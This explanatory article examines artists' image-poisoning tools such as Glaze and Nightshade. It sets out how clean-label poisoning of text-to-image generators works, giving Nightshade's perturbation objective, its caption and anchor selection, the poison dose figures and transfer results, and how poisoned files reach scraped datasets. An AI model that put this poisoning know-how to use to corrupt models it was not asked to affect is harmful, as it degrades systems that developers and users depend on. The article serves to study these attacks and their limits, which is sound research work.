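# Artists' image-poisoning tools as a model of training-data corruption

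## How image generators learn from scraped art, and what the protective tools try to do

Image-poisoning tools are programs that slightly change the pixels of a picture before its owner publishes it, so that an image generator trained on the picture learns something false. The best known are Glaze (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023) and Nightshade (Shan, Ding et al., 2023). The same group at the University of Chicago made both tools, which are free, for artists who object to models being trained on their work without permission. The small change is called a perturbation, written δ, and a picture x with a perturbation added is a poisoned image, x + δ.

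### Where the training pictures come from

A text-to-image generator learns from images paired with captions. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built a very large public collection of these pairs. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched each page's code for images with alt-text, the short description that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind users. They discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or an image smaller than five kilobytes. They then scored the rest with CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits a picture, and dropped every English pair below 0.28. This filtering removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. No step checked for copyright. The developers of Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most research on protective tools, trained it on subsets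 of this collection.

LAION-5B lists web addresses and captions, so anyone training on it still has to fetch the pictures, and the artist cannot know when that will happen. An artist who poisons a picture controls its pixels but often has no say over the caption paired with it. *Lens* (2026), a report on a recent generator, describes alt-text from the web as often short and sometimes wrong, and says the generator did best when trained on detailed captions alone. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset, describes training a generator on captions written by two other AI models.

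### What training does with a picture

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion. It begins with an encoder, a network that compresses the image x into a much smaller array of numbers z, called a latent. The training program adds random noise n to z, in an amount that depends on a randomly chosen step t, and so produces a noisy version z_t. A separate network, the denoiser, receives z_t, the step t and the caption y, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the denoiser's weights θ to reduce

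average of ‖ n − n_θ(z_t, t, y) ‖²

where n_θ is the predicted noise. The formula is just the squared gap between the noise that went in and the denoiser's guess at it. The caption makes the guess easier, since a grey smear with the caption "dog" probably hides four legs and a snout. Over millions of pairs the denoiser comes to tie words to visual features.

Generation runs the other way. The program starts from pure noise, feeds in the user's prompt, applies the denoiser repeatedly, and passes the result to a decoder, which turns the latent back into pixels (*What the DAAM*, 2022). In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser has about 860 million weights and the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, has another 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

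The encoder matters most for poisoning. It is the model's feature extractor, written Φ, and the denoiser works only on its output. Two pictures that look the same to a person can have quite different features. If a perturbation barely changes how an image x looks but moves Φ(x) a long way, the model trains on features that don't match the picture people see.

The encoder is also a convenient target because it tends to stay the same. Rombach and colleagues stress that a developer can train it once and reuse it for many generators. As Liang and Wu (2023) point out in *Mist*, most fine-tuning methods also leave it unchanged, probably because changing it could disrupt the latents the denoiser depends on. An artist with a copy of a public encoder can therefore work out how a future model will encode a picture, provided the model's developer keeps that encoder or a similar one.

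That proviso is now less likely to hold. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator that keeps the arrangement of encoder, denoiser and decoder but has a new encoder, which shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold, where open models usually shrink it eightfold. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the usual encoder with SigLIP-2, a network made for recognising images. The Glaze group tested perturbations computed on one extractor against a mimic who used another, and more than 90% of the artists who judged the results still rated the protection successful. But those extractors were from the Stable Diffusion era, so the test is little evidence of how well the protection would work against a design like SigLIP-2.

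### Base models and fine-tuning

A base model is a general model trained on a very large scraped dataset. Training one is expensive. The first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of GPU time, or $600,000, according to the Nightshade paper. So developers often take an existing model and continue training it on newly collected data. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were all made this way from earlier versions.

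Developers in 2026 still train image generators in stages. The Qwen Team trained for 700,000 steps at low resolution, then for 250,000 at higher resolutions, and finished with 10,000 steps on a strictly filtered set, partly picked by hand. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes the same sequence. A poisoned image from the open web is most likely to get in during the long early stages, which use too many images for people to inspect.

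Individuals can also fine-tune a model themselves, and this practice was what first alarmed illustrators. Someone downloads an open base model, collects as few as 20 works by one artist, captions them with the artist's name and trains the model a little further on them. The training takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, according to the Glaze paper by Shan and colleagues. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the resulting model away. DreamBooth, a popular technique, trains the model to associate the new images with a rare made-up word such as "sks", so that using the word in a prompt produces what the images show.

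Famous artists have a further problem, because the base model may already have learned their styles. A prompt for a painting "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" works without fine-tuning because the training data includes many of the Polish artist's pictures labeled with his name. Generated images can also include artists' signatures. May (2026), in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, reported that fake New Yorker cartoons from ChatGPT carried real cartoonists' names.

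### Poison with a true caption

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves in a way its trainer does not want. A crude way to poison an image generator is to give images false captions. An attacker who wants to corrupt the model's concept of "dog" uploads photographs of cats captioned as dogs. If enough of them enter the training set, a user who types "a dog running in snow" gets a cat.

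Crude poison is easy to catch because anyone can see that the caption doesn't match the image, and the CLIP filter that Schuhmann and colleagues used is meant to remove such pairs. Clean-label poisoning avoids a visible mismatch. The attacker takes a real photograph of a dog, keeps the caption "dog", and adds a perturbation that moves the photograph's features towards those of a cat. The pair still looks correct to a person, but the denoiser trains on a caption about a dog paired with features like a cat's.

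Researchers first developed clean-label poisoning against classifiers, models that sort images into categories. It uses much the same optimisation as the better-known adversarial example, a doctored picture that makes an already trained classifier give one wrong answer. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) note in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* that the artist's perturbation differs because it has to work on a model that someone will train later, with an architecture and settings the artist does not know.

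### Protecting one artist, or damaging the model for everyone

Glaze uses clean-label poisoning against fine-tuning. For each user it picks a target style T at random from styles moderately far from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for a painter of realistic portraits. A style-transfer model repaints the artist's picture x in that style, with the subject and composition kept, and the repainted copy, Ω(x, T), stays on the artist's computer. Glaze then searches for the perturbation δ that brings Φ(x + δ) as close as possible to Φ(Ω(x, T)), while a measure of visible difference called LPIPS stays under a limit p, set at 0.05 in most of the paper's tests. Because x and its repainted copy show the same things, nearly all of the permitted change goes into style. A mimic who fine-tunes on such pictures gets a model that ties the artist's name to something nearer T. (The overview by Martin and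 colleagues has Glaze maximising the distance between the two sets of features, which is the wrong way round.)

The group asked working artists to judge whether the protection had worked. With Stable Diffusion as the base model, the artists rated it successful 93.3% of the time, against 4.6% when the mimic trained on untouched art. These figures depend on how the mimic trains. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) replaced the Glaze group's fine-tuning script with a standard one and found the protection much weaker, even before they tried to remove it.

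Mist, a tool by Liang and Wu, optimizes the perturbation for two goals. One is to raise the denoiser's prediction error on the picture, and the other is to move the picture's latent towards that of an unrelated image, by default a dense pattern made from the word "MIST". Users can adjust the balance between the two, because each works better against some methods of imitation than against others.

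Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) designed *Anti-DreamBooth* to stop people from making fake photographs of a particular person, and they tested it on faces. Their perturbation raises the denoiser's error. Because the denoiser changes as it trains on the perturbed pictures, one version of the method repeatedly fine-tunes a stand-in model, computes the perturbation against it, and then fine-tunes the stand-in on the perturbed pictures. Hönig and colleagues later found that Anti-DreamBooth also disrupts the imitation of art styles, and studies of artists' tools now often include it.

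All three tools defend against a mimic who has a handful of pictures, and their designers mostly assume that the artist has treated nearly all of them. The contamination rate ε, the share of training examples that are corrupted, is then close to 1. Glaze can work at a lower rate. When only a quarter of the mimic's pictures carried the perturbation, raters still judged the protection successful in 87.2% of ratings. A quarter would still be an enormous share of a base model's training data.

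Nightshade targets the base model. It shifts images of one concept towards the features of an unrelated one, so that anyone who later prompts the model for the first concept gets bad results. The poisoned images are a tiny fraction of the training set. Ten thousand among 600 million would make ε less than 0.002%. Glaze's method works poorly at such small fractions. When Shan and colleagues adapted it to attack a single concept in a general model, they needed about 800 poisoned images, roughly as many as an attack using only false captions.

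Nightshade and Glaze also differ in purpose. Companies can ignore opt-out lists and the files that ask web crawlers to stay away, and artists have no reliable way to find out which companies do. The Nightshade group hopes that the risk of a damaged model will give companies a reason to respect such requests or pay for licences, which would benefit artists in general. Glaze is designed to hide an individual artist's style from a mimic with 20 pictures, which Nightshade is not designed to do. Glaze, in turn, is not designed to harm a company that trains on billions. The success or failure of one tool is therefore little evidence about the other, though press coverage and artists' forums tend to conflate them.

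### Why these users interest theorists

Researchers who study corrupted data mathematically usually assume a single opponent who controls a fixed share of the training set and chooses the corruptions that do the most damage. Artists using a free program fit this assumption poorly, because there are many of them and each decides alone what to treat and where to post it. The Nightshade paper suggests that owners might coordinate. Disney, for example, could treat its pictures of Cinderella and agree with other owners on a shared term such as "mermaid", but the software does not require this. An artist also cannot see the rest of the dataset, including other poisoned images, or tell which pictures a trainer will collect.

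Yet artists all run the same published program, so their perturbations are built the same way, and a trainer can download the program as easily as an artist can. The tools do include some variety. Glaze selects its target style at random, and Nightshade samples its captions at random so that a defender cannot simply repeat the attack.

An artist can replace a poisoned picture on a portfolio site, but not the copy a scraper has already taken. Hönig and colleagues regard this as a lasting disadvantage, because whoever trains the model acts after the artist and can choose a method to try to get around the protection. According to Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.1 of the software added changes to resist a new attack, and version 2.2 is now out. Pictures that scrapers copied before those releases still carry the older perturbation.

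To prove anything about how much harm artists using these tools can do, or how well a trainer can guard against it, a theorist has to specify which examples the artists may alter, how they may alter them, and what they know when they do. Which formal model of data corruption fits a crowd that uses the same method, acts without a plan, and cannot retract its changes?

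## How Nightshade poisons a single concept

Shan and colleagues attacked one concept at a time, so they could change what a generator draws without poisoning a large share of its training set. What a model draws for "dog" depends mostly on the pictures of dogs it trained on, which are far fewer than the pictures in the whole dataset. Poisoning attacks on other kinds of model typically have to corrupt close to 20% of the training set, which would be 120 million pictures in a dataset of 600 million.

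### How few pictures a concept has

The group measured this in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million image-caption pairs. They treated the nouns in the captions as concepts and calculated the share of pairs that mention each one, which they call its word frequency. More than 92% of the concepts each appear in less than 0.04% of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000.

A picture captioned "puppy" also affects how a model draws dogs, but a count of the word "dog" misses it. The group therefore computed a second figure, semantic frequency, which includes pictures of related concepts. They used CLIP's text encoder to turn each concept into a list of numbers, and counted two concepts as related if the distance between their lists was under 4.8, a cut-off they based on the distances between synonyms. Semantic frequencies are higher than word frequencies, but more than 92% of concepts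 still fall below 0.2%.

The four concepts below are words that people often type into Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The last column is semantic frequency multiplied by 600 million.

| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency | Related pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% | 5.6 million |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 280,000 |
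| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 |

"Neon" appears in fewer captions than "fantasy" but has about twenty times as many related pictures. An attacker who chose a concept only by how often its word appears in captions could pick a poor target, because semantic frequency, which counts related pictures, better predicted how easily an attack succeeds.

### The attack with mismatched captions

Before building Nightshade, Shan and colleagues tried the crude attack to test whether the scarcity of pictures alone makes a model vulnerable. With "dog" as the target concept and "cat" as the destination, they paired captions that mention dogs but not cats with pictures that show cats but no dogs.

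The researchers trained one model from scratch on data that included an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each target concept. After they added 500 mismatched image-caption pairs, the model failed on the target concept 82% of the time according to human raters and 77% according to an automatic classifier. With 1,000 pairs, it failed 98% of the time according to the raters and 92% according to the classifier. The three other models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pictures and were harder to corrupt, but 750 pairs still worked about 85% of the time and 1,000 pairs more than 90%.

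Developers have since changed how they caption pictures, which has largely closed off the simple form of the attack. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the documentation of 13 image generators. Three disclosed nothing about their training data or captions. Among the rest, every model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used captions written by a vision-language model, which describes pictures in words. Given the picture of a cat, such a model writes "cat", and this replaces the false caption.

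A poisoned image with a true caption doesn't have this weakness. The captioning model still describes a dog, because the perturbation targets the generator's feature extractor and doesn't carry over to the captioner. Wu and colleagues, from the same Chicago laboratory as the Nightshade group, cite the Nightshade experiments as direct evidence of this.

### Building one poisoned image

Nightshade starts from a collection of ordinary captioned pictures of the target concept C, a destination concept A, and an open image generator.

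Nightshade first uses the generator's text encoder to score how close each caption is to the bare word C. It keeps the 5,000 closest and draws at random as many as it needs. If C is "dog", "A photo of a dog" would score higher than "Our summer picnic by the lake, with the neighbours and their dog".

The program then creates anchor images by prompting the generator with "a photo of a cat" or, if A is a style, "a painting in the style of" A. The results are plain, typical pictures of A. They are not published and only supply target features.

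Finally, for each caption the program takes the picture x that belongs with it, picks an anchor image x_a, and searches for the perturbation δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖_LPIPS − p, 0)

Φ is again the feature extractor (F in the Nightshade paper), and the first term is the squared distance between the features of the poisoned image and those of the anchor.

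The second term limits how visible the change is. LPIPS, short for "learned perceptual image patch similarity", compares two pictures by running both through a network trained to recognise images and measuring how far its internal responses differ. Its designers weighted those differences to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike. A value of zero means no difference. Despite the notation, ‖δ‖_LPIPS depends on x as well as δ, because it compares x + δ with x. The same δ can be obvious on a clear sky and invisible on gravel.

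The limit p is 0.07, a little looser than the 0.05 in most of the Glaze tests. While the visible difference stays under p, the max() makes the penalty in the second term zero. Above p, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess, at a rate set by the weight α. The limit is therefore soft, and the program can exceed it slightly if doing so brings the features much closer.

A photograph of a dog in snow, 512 pixels on each side and captioned "a dog in the snow", holds 786,432 colour values, which the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2 compresses to 16,384 numbers. The program encodes the photograph and a generated picture of a cat, then measures the distance between the two encodings. At the start, the change to the photograph, δ, is zero, and so is the penalty. For each colour value, the program works out whether raising or lowering it would bring the encoded dog closer to the encoded cat, and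 shifts the value slightly in that direction. Then it repeats the calculation.

Once LPIPS passes 0.07, any further change has to bring the image's features close enough to the cat's to outweigh the added visibility. The search stops after 500 steps. A person still sees the same dog in the same snow, perhaps with a faint texture where the picture was smooth, but the image's features are now much like a cat's.

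How closely the features of a poisoned dog picture resemble a cat's depends on which network computes them. Martin and colleagues analysed the perturbations of Glaze and Nightshade and described their effect as "structured feature-level deformation rather than semantic dislocation". In their analysis, protected pictures still grouped together by what they depict, with the mark of the tool as a smaller pattern inside each group. This finding does not contradict the Nightshade design, because they studied features inside a network built to detect perturbations and not inside a generator's encoder. It is consistent with the results from captioning models, which also still describe the picture as a dog.

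### Why a few images can outweigh many

Each training example shifts the denoiser's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that example. Shan and colleagues reason that poisoned examples outweigh clean ones when the shifts they cause are large and all in the same direction.

Clean pictures of dogs push a model's weights in different directions during training. One is a close-up of a terrier, another shows greyhounds on a track, a third is a cartoon, and many captions mention a dog only in passing. Much of each update therefore reflects the setting or drawing style. Nightshade's image-caption pairs are designed to avoid this variety. Their captions are about dogs and little else, and their image features all come from plain pictures of cats, so the pairs repeatedly move the weights tied to "dog" in the same direction. The updates are also large, because a model that already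 draws dogs well makes a large error when a dog caption is paired with a cat's features.

If this is right, most of Nightshade's advantage over the crude attack comes from its choice of captions and anchors, and the perturbation serves to hide the poison.

Wu and colleagues found some support for the point about size. They perturbed pictures so that a captioning model would mislabel them, then compared these with unperturbed pictures that they mislabeled by hand. The perturbed pictures produced larger errors in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and poisoned it more often, 95% of the time against 85%. The advantage disappeared on FLUX, a newer and much larger model, because both kinds of poison worked almost every time.

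### The 2024 experiments

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs from the public Conceptual Captions dataset. The other three were already trained, and the team trained them further on new pictures: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL, and DeepFloyd, which generates pixels directly rather than working on latents. Each update used 100,000 pictures according to the paper's main text, but 50,000 according to its appendix.

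The researchers attacked 121 concepts, including 91 everyday objects such as "dog" and "boat" and 30 art styles, from impressionism to anime. After poisoning a model, they prompted it for the target concept and judged the pictures in two ways. First, a CLIP classifier assigned each picture to one of the objects or styles, and the attack counted as a success if the classifier chose anything other than the target concept. With clean models, this happens less than 8% of the time. Second, 185 people recruited online each viewed 20 pictures and rated how accurately the prompt described each one on a five-point scale. The two lowest ratings counted as success.

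With 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. About 100 were enough for a successful attack on all four models, less than a fifth of what the crude attack needed. At that number, Stable Diffusion XL produced images of the destination concept. With 200, the attack succeeded more than 84% of the time.

These rates leave out some of the damage. A picture that the classifier accepts as a dog can still have six legs. When the raters looked only at pictures that had passed as correct, they found 40% of them usable after 25 poisoned images and 20% after 50. The group also inspected the parts of Stable Diffusion 2 that link words to regions of a picture. In the clean model, the region linked to "hat" had the shape of a hat. After 200 poisoned images aimed at "banana", it had the shape of a banana. (Poisoning one concept also affects its neighbours, and poisoning many can damage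 the whole model.)

The first tests gave the attacker a large advantage by making the perturbations with the feature extractor of the clean target model, which an artist rarely has. A further experiment made poison with each of the four models and tested it against all four. Success rates ranged from 72% to 96%. The top of that range probably overstates how well the poison transfers, because the results include attacks on the same model used to make the poison, where one would expect the best results. Even 72% is high, but three of the four are latent diffusion models of the same generation with similar encoders, and poison transfers more easily between similar models than to a new kind of model.

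The attacker also controlled the captions, which artists often cannot do. If a trainer pairs the picture with a long machine-written description in which "dog" is one detail of many, the pair should, by the group's reasoning, affect the target concept less directly. The experiments also trained on all the poisoned images without filtering or altering any. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a detector for Nightshade's perturbations.

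### What "2%" and "100 images" mean

Two figures from the paper circulate widely. One is that about 100 poisoned images can corrupt a concept, and the other is that the poison has to equal about 2% of the clean training data related to the concept. They come from different experiments, and at the scale of a commercial model they imply very different numbers of poisoned images.

The 2% figure comes from the model trained from scratch. Shan and colleagues added more and more clean pictures related to a target concept and found that the number of poisoned images needed for success rose in proportion, staying at around 2% on average. For the typical concept in that model, with its 2,260 related pictures, 2% is only about 45 images. (That is slightly optimistic next to the group's other results, in which 50 images succeeded 70% to 80% of the time.)

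If the same proportion held for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "alien" would take about 1,400 images and "fantasy" about 5,600. "Neon" would take more than 110,000 and "portrait" nearly 400,000. These figures are an untested linear extrapolation from a model trained on 1 million images to one trained on 600 million. But they are the better guide to how many poisoned images artists would need if a company trained a new base model, and a large online community could produce enough for niche concepts.

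The figure of 100 images applies to the three finished models, which had already learned each concept from nearly a million clean pictures. That is about one poisoned image for every ten thousand clean ones, far below 2%. The most recent training data matters more than this overall ratio, though, and the updates were small. If the new data had the same mix as LAION-Aesthetic, an average target concept would make up about 0.16% of it, or 160 pictures in 100,000. A hundred poisoned images would then be more than a third of the update's images for that concept. If the update actually contained 50,000 pictures, the number given in the appendix, they would be the majority.

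A company that updates its model on 100 million pictures instead of 100,000 brings in a thousand times as many clean dog pictures. It is unknown whether 100 poisoned images would still have any effect, because the group's measurements of how the required number grows cover only the model trained from scratch.

The test of persistence has the same weakness. The group poisoned a model with 500 images for a concept and then trained it on another 200,000 clean samples, after which the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. At 0.16%, about 320 of those clean samples would relate to the average concept, fewer than the 500 poisoned images. The result shows that the poison survives brief ordinary training. It provides little evidence about whether the poison would survive a long retraining on millions of pictures, or training on clean pictures of the damaged concept that a developer deliberately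 collected.

The 2% figure is also puzzling, because a generator that fitted its training data perfectly would reproduce the mixture it was given. If 2% of the pictures captioned "dog" had a cat's features, about 2% of its dogs would come out as cats, but Nightshade's success rate is far higher. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, which may let a few poisoned images dominate if they change the model strongly and consistently. The test prompts may also contribute, because they are short and plain, much closer to the poisoned captions than to most captions that mention a dog. The success rates alone are not enough to tell how much each factor contributes. If the test prompts are the main reason, users who type long, detailed prompts would get poisoned results less often than the tests suggest.

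### Replications and newer models

No group outside the Chicago laboratory appears to have repeated the single-concept experiments, either on the original four models or on later ones. The computing time required is probably one reason. Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pictures only once, and the run took ten days on one high-end graphics processor.

The closest thing to an independent test examined the imitation of one artist's style rather than the poisoning of a base model. In *Effectiveness of Image Protection Software Against Image Generation Tool Training*, Januseva and Zarina (2025) trained eight small models on illustrations that one of them had made. They trained one model on the untouched pictures and the other seven on versions treated with Glaze, Nightshade or Mist at various strengths. They then asked 71 people, both artists and non-artists,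 to evaluate the results.

To work on the generators of 2025 and 2026, Nightshade has to do two things. Its perturbation must move the picture's features inside whatever encoder the trainer uses, and the mismatch between caption and features must then teach the denoiser something false. Wu and colleagues provide good evidence that the second step still works. Their own attack makes a captioning model describe a picture of a statue, say, as a cat, so the trainer unknowingly ends up with a mismatched pair. With 125 such pictures for each of 25 concepts, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on Stable Diffusion XL and 99% on FLUX. FLUX has 12 billion weights and uses a transformer, a different type of network, as its denoiser, but neither its size nor its new design gave any protection. The dose was heavy, though, with poisoned pictures making up a quarter of the fine-tuning set (3,125 of 12,500).

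They did not run Nightshade on FLUX, and they are pessimistic about the first part. They write that clean-label poison made for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models". This is hard to reconcile with the transfer rates of 72% and above that their own laboratory had reported for Nightshade. Transfer probably depends on how closely related the models are, and their experiments on captioning models support this. A perturbation made for one captioner fooled other captioners less than 1% of the time. When they optimised against eight image encoders at once, the average rose to 58%, but it was only 19% for CogVLM, whose encoder had been trained differently from those eight. A version of Nightshade built against several encoders might also transfer better, but it might still fail on models whose encoders were trained differently.

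Work on other poisons also suggests that they work mainly by exploiting the encoder. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) applied a perturbation method descended from Anti-DreamBooth directly to the latents, so that it could not exploit the encoder. The attack became much weaker, and the paper concluded that the denoiser itself is very robust. Nightshade's success on DeepFloyd is therefore surprising, since DeepFloyd has no such encoder. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make several poisons, not including Nightshade, and tested them in small-scale fine-tuning of later versions. Their effect shrank on one variant of Stable Diffusion 2.1, even though it belongs to the same family of models.

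Perturbations can also affect newer encoders. The encoder in older versions of Stable Diffusion keeps four numbers for each small patch of the picture. *Copying As Defense* (2026) describes how to adapt PhotoGuard, an older protection, to two recent image editors whose encoders keep 16 and 48. PhotoGuard moves a picture's encoding towards that of a plain grey image, just as the first term of Nightshade's formula moves it towards that of the cat. *BlurGuard* (2025) likewise presents protections against Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a version of FLUX. Both projects, however, aim to stop someone from editing a protected picture with a finished model. The editor processes that one picture, so the perturbation acts at full strength. In training, clean pictures of the same concept dilute the effect of a poisoned image, and nobody has published a test of Nightshade in training with a newer encoder of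 this kind.

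## Who uses the tools, and what reaches a training set

In their laboratory experiments, Shan and colleagues made every poisoned image themselves and put all of them into the training data. In practice, artists have to install the program, treat their work and post it. Websites and model developers then shrink, copy, filter and recaption the images before a model trains on them.

### Counting downloads

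Nightshade came out as an app on 18 January 2024, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. Glaze had already been out for ten months. In 2024 Claire Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department, put Glaze at 3.75 million downloads. Ben Zhao, whose laboratory makes both tools, put it at five million for its first 21 months, to around December 2024. The count had reached almost seven million by the time University of Chicago Magazine published *Poisoning the machine*, an undated report on one of Zhao's talks.

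The largest figure in circulation, more than 8.8 million, covers both Glaze and Nightshade. It appears in TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025), a press release of 18 June about LightShed, the detector that the university's researchers helped build. The LightShed project page credits the figure to a Forbes article of 3 April 2025, so it was more than two months old when the press release came out. Neither page gives separate figures for the two tools. If Glaze's seven million dates from about the same time, Nightshade accounts for roughly two million.

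These are counts of downloads, and one artist can add several by installing updates or using two computers. Some people download a program out of curiosity and never run it again, and others are researchers who want to break it. The counts also miss artists who use WebGlaze, the web version of Glaze, which requires no download. In the dissertation *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, Shan (2025) writes of "millions of users", but that total also includes Fawkes, an earlier program against facial recognition. The download figures are consistent with millions of users but don't establish that there are that many.

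The number of poisoned images online is even less certain. If one in a hundred of Nightshade's roughly two million downloads led someone to post ten treated pictures, there would be 200,000 of them. If one in four led to a hundred, there would be 50 million. Both assumptions are invented, and the download figures give no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Why an artist might not bother

The Glaze group asked artists whether they would post treated versions of their work in place of the originals. Shan reports that their willingness fell as the perturbation grew. The survey measured willingness rather than use, and neither it nor the download counts show what share of working artists treat their pictures regularly. The developers' publications about the software suggest why many would not.

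One reason is that Nightshade's changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, a limitation the developers acknowledge in a statement quoted in Creative Bloq's *It's a watershed moment*. A cartoonist therefore sacrifices more image quality than someone who paints in thick, broken strokes. The developers added a low-intensity setting for people who care most about appearance, but it weakens the poison.

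The tools' computing demands also limit who can use them. On Windows, Nightshade can use a graphics card only if it is a supported Nvidia model with more than 4 gigabytes of memory, and some cheaper Nvidia cards cause trouble. Without a suitable card, the program runs on the main processor, where a job that should take 20 minutes can take five hours if other large programs are open, according to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*. The Mac version needs one of Apple's own chips, and could not use their graphics hardware until version 1.0.2 in April 2024. The Windows program is a 2.6-gigabyte download, and on both systems the app then downloads about 4 gigabytes of other files, according to the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page. The university's research group built WebGlaze because many artists' computers might not be able to run Glaze.

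The developers advise artists who fear imitation not to post pictures treated only with Nightshade, because it does not hide a personal style. They recommend running Nightshade first and Glaze second, though the marks may be more visible and the two programs interfere with each other somewhat.

The reward for using Nightshade is indirect. In Altitude Accelerator's interview *Generative AI is a Crisis for Copyright Law*, Zhao compares the program to hot sauce that someone puts on their lunch in case a thief eats it. If companies bought licences to avoid the poison, artists who never ran Nightshade would benefit as much as those who did, so fewer people will probably use it than want it to work. Doubts about how long the tools will last probably discourage use too. "These are not future-proof tools," the computer scientist Gautam Kamath told Scientific American.

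Artists who use Nightshade are unlikely to be a random sample of artists. They probably have better computers than most, feel more strongly about AI, and are more likely to make richly textured work. If so, poisoned images will be more common among fantasy paintings than among logos.

### What the app decides and what the artist decides

An artist using the released app loads one or more pictures and chooses two settings. Intensity determines how much the program changes the picture, and render quality determines how long it searches for the best perturbation at that intensity. These settings probably correspond to the paper's visibility limit p and number of search steps, but the guide gives no numbers for either.

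The app also needs a tag for the target concept. It analyses the picture and suggests one, which the artist can correct. The tag should be a single word for the main thing in the picture. A photograph of a girl in a forest would be tagged "girl", and a picture of Supergirl should be tagged "supergirl". Because the app changes only pixels, the developers ask artists to put the same word in the alt-text, the caption or elsewhere near the picture.

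The guide describes no setting for the destination concept. The developers explain that Nightshade has the strongest effect when it makes the same change to all pictures of a concept, so that every car, for example, looks like a cow to the model. Presumably the software assigns each tag the same destination for every user, since artists working separately could not otherwise all settle on cows, but the guide does not confirm this or list the pairs. It also does not specify whether "girl" and "supergirl" share a destination, or what the program does with a tag its developers did not foresee. Nightshade uses the same pretrained models as Glaze, but the guide does not name them, so an artist cannot tell from it which encoder the perturbation is meant to fool.

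The attacker in the paper's experiments had far more control.

| | Attacker in the experiments | Artist using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Draws from the 5,000 whose captions best fit the concept | Uses their own work, whatever it shows |
| Target concept | Aims a whole batch at one concept | Checks a one-word tag for each picture |
| Destination concept | Chooses it | Has no setting for it |
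| Caption | Controls it | Can write alt-text, which a trainer may replace |
| Strength | Uses a fixed limit on visible change | Chooses intensity and render quality |
| Entry into training | Certain | Depends on the scraper and the filters |

An artist's picture of a dog might be a market scene with a small dog in one corner. The paper's method would probably have excluded such a picture because its caption would be mostly about the market. The average picture from the app is therefore likely to be weaker poison than the average picture in the experiments, even when the perturbation is equally good. If so, the paper's figure of 100 images is too low for artists, even before accounting for the small size of the updates in those tests.

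### From upload to dataset

An artist may run Nightshade on a painting and then upload it to a gallery site. Many sites shrink large pictures and save them again as compressed JPEG files, and both steps discard fine detail. The University of Chicago team tells users to do any resizing or watermarking before they run the tool, but artists can't control what the site does after the upload.

Glaze's protection remained high in its developers' own tests when a mimic compressed the pictures as JPEGs. Nightshade's developers intended its changes to survive cropping, compression and added noise, according to Weights & Biases' *Nightshade A New Tool to Protect Artists Against AI Bad Actors*. That article is a second-hand summary of the design and does not test it.

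Compression can remove a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it. JPEG compression completely stopped the basic version of Wu and colleagues' attack on captioning models. When they added a simulation of JPEG to the search for the perturbation, the attack fooled the captioner 89% of the time despite the compression. The formula in the Nightshade paper includes no such simulation. Nightshade's perturbation targets a different kind of encoder and may survive compression better, but that needs to be measured on pictures that have passed through a gallery site.

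A poisoned image can affect a model only if a crawler collects it. Many crawlers ignore robots.txt, the file websites use to ask them to stay away. Artists can also refuse in an image's metadata, but Shan points out that most platforms strip that out. Neither kind of refusal covers copies posted elsewhere. If a company respects an opt-out, it also keeps the poisoned image out of its model. This suits Nightshade's purpose, because the poison then reaches only the companies that ignore such requests.

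Working illustrators' pictures end up in training data. Keegan, a journalist and former illustrator, writes in *Meet Nightshade* (2023) that he found some of his own images in a training set. But LAION-5B was compiled in 2022, before either tool was released, so a picture it lists can be poisoned only if someone has since replaced the file at the picture's web address.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) tested this kind of replacement on a copy of an earlier, smaller LAION collection. The researchers looked for suitable captions whose pictures were hosted on domains that anyone could buy for a total of $1,000. They replaced those pictures only in their own copy and trained a CLIP model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. Making a model misclassify one chosen picture is a much narrower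 goal than changing how a generator draws dragons, so this success rate can't be used to predict Nightshade's. The experiment does show that an attacker can use captions that other people wrote. An artist who still controls an old portfolio address could replace the files there without buying anything.

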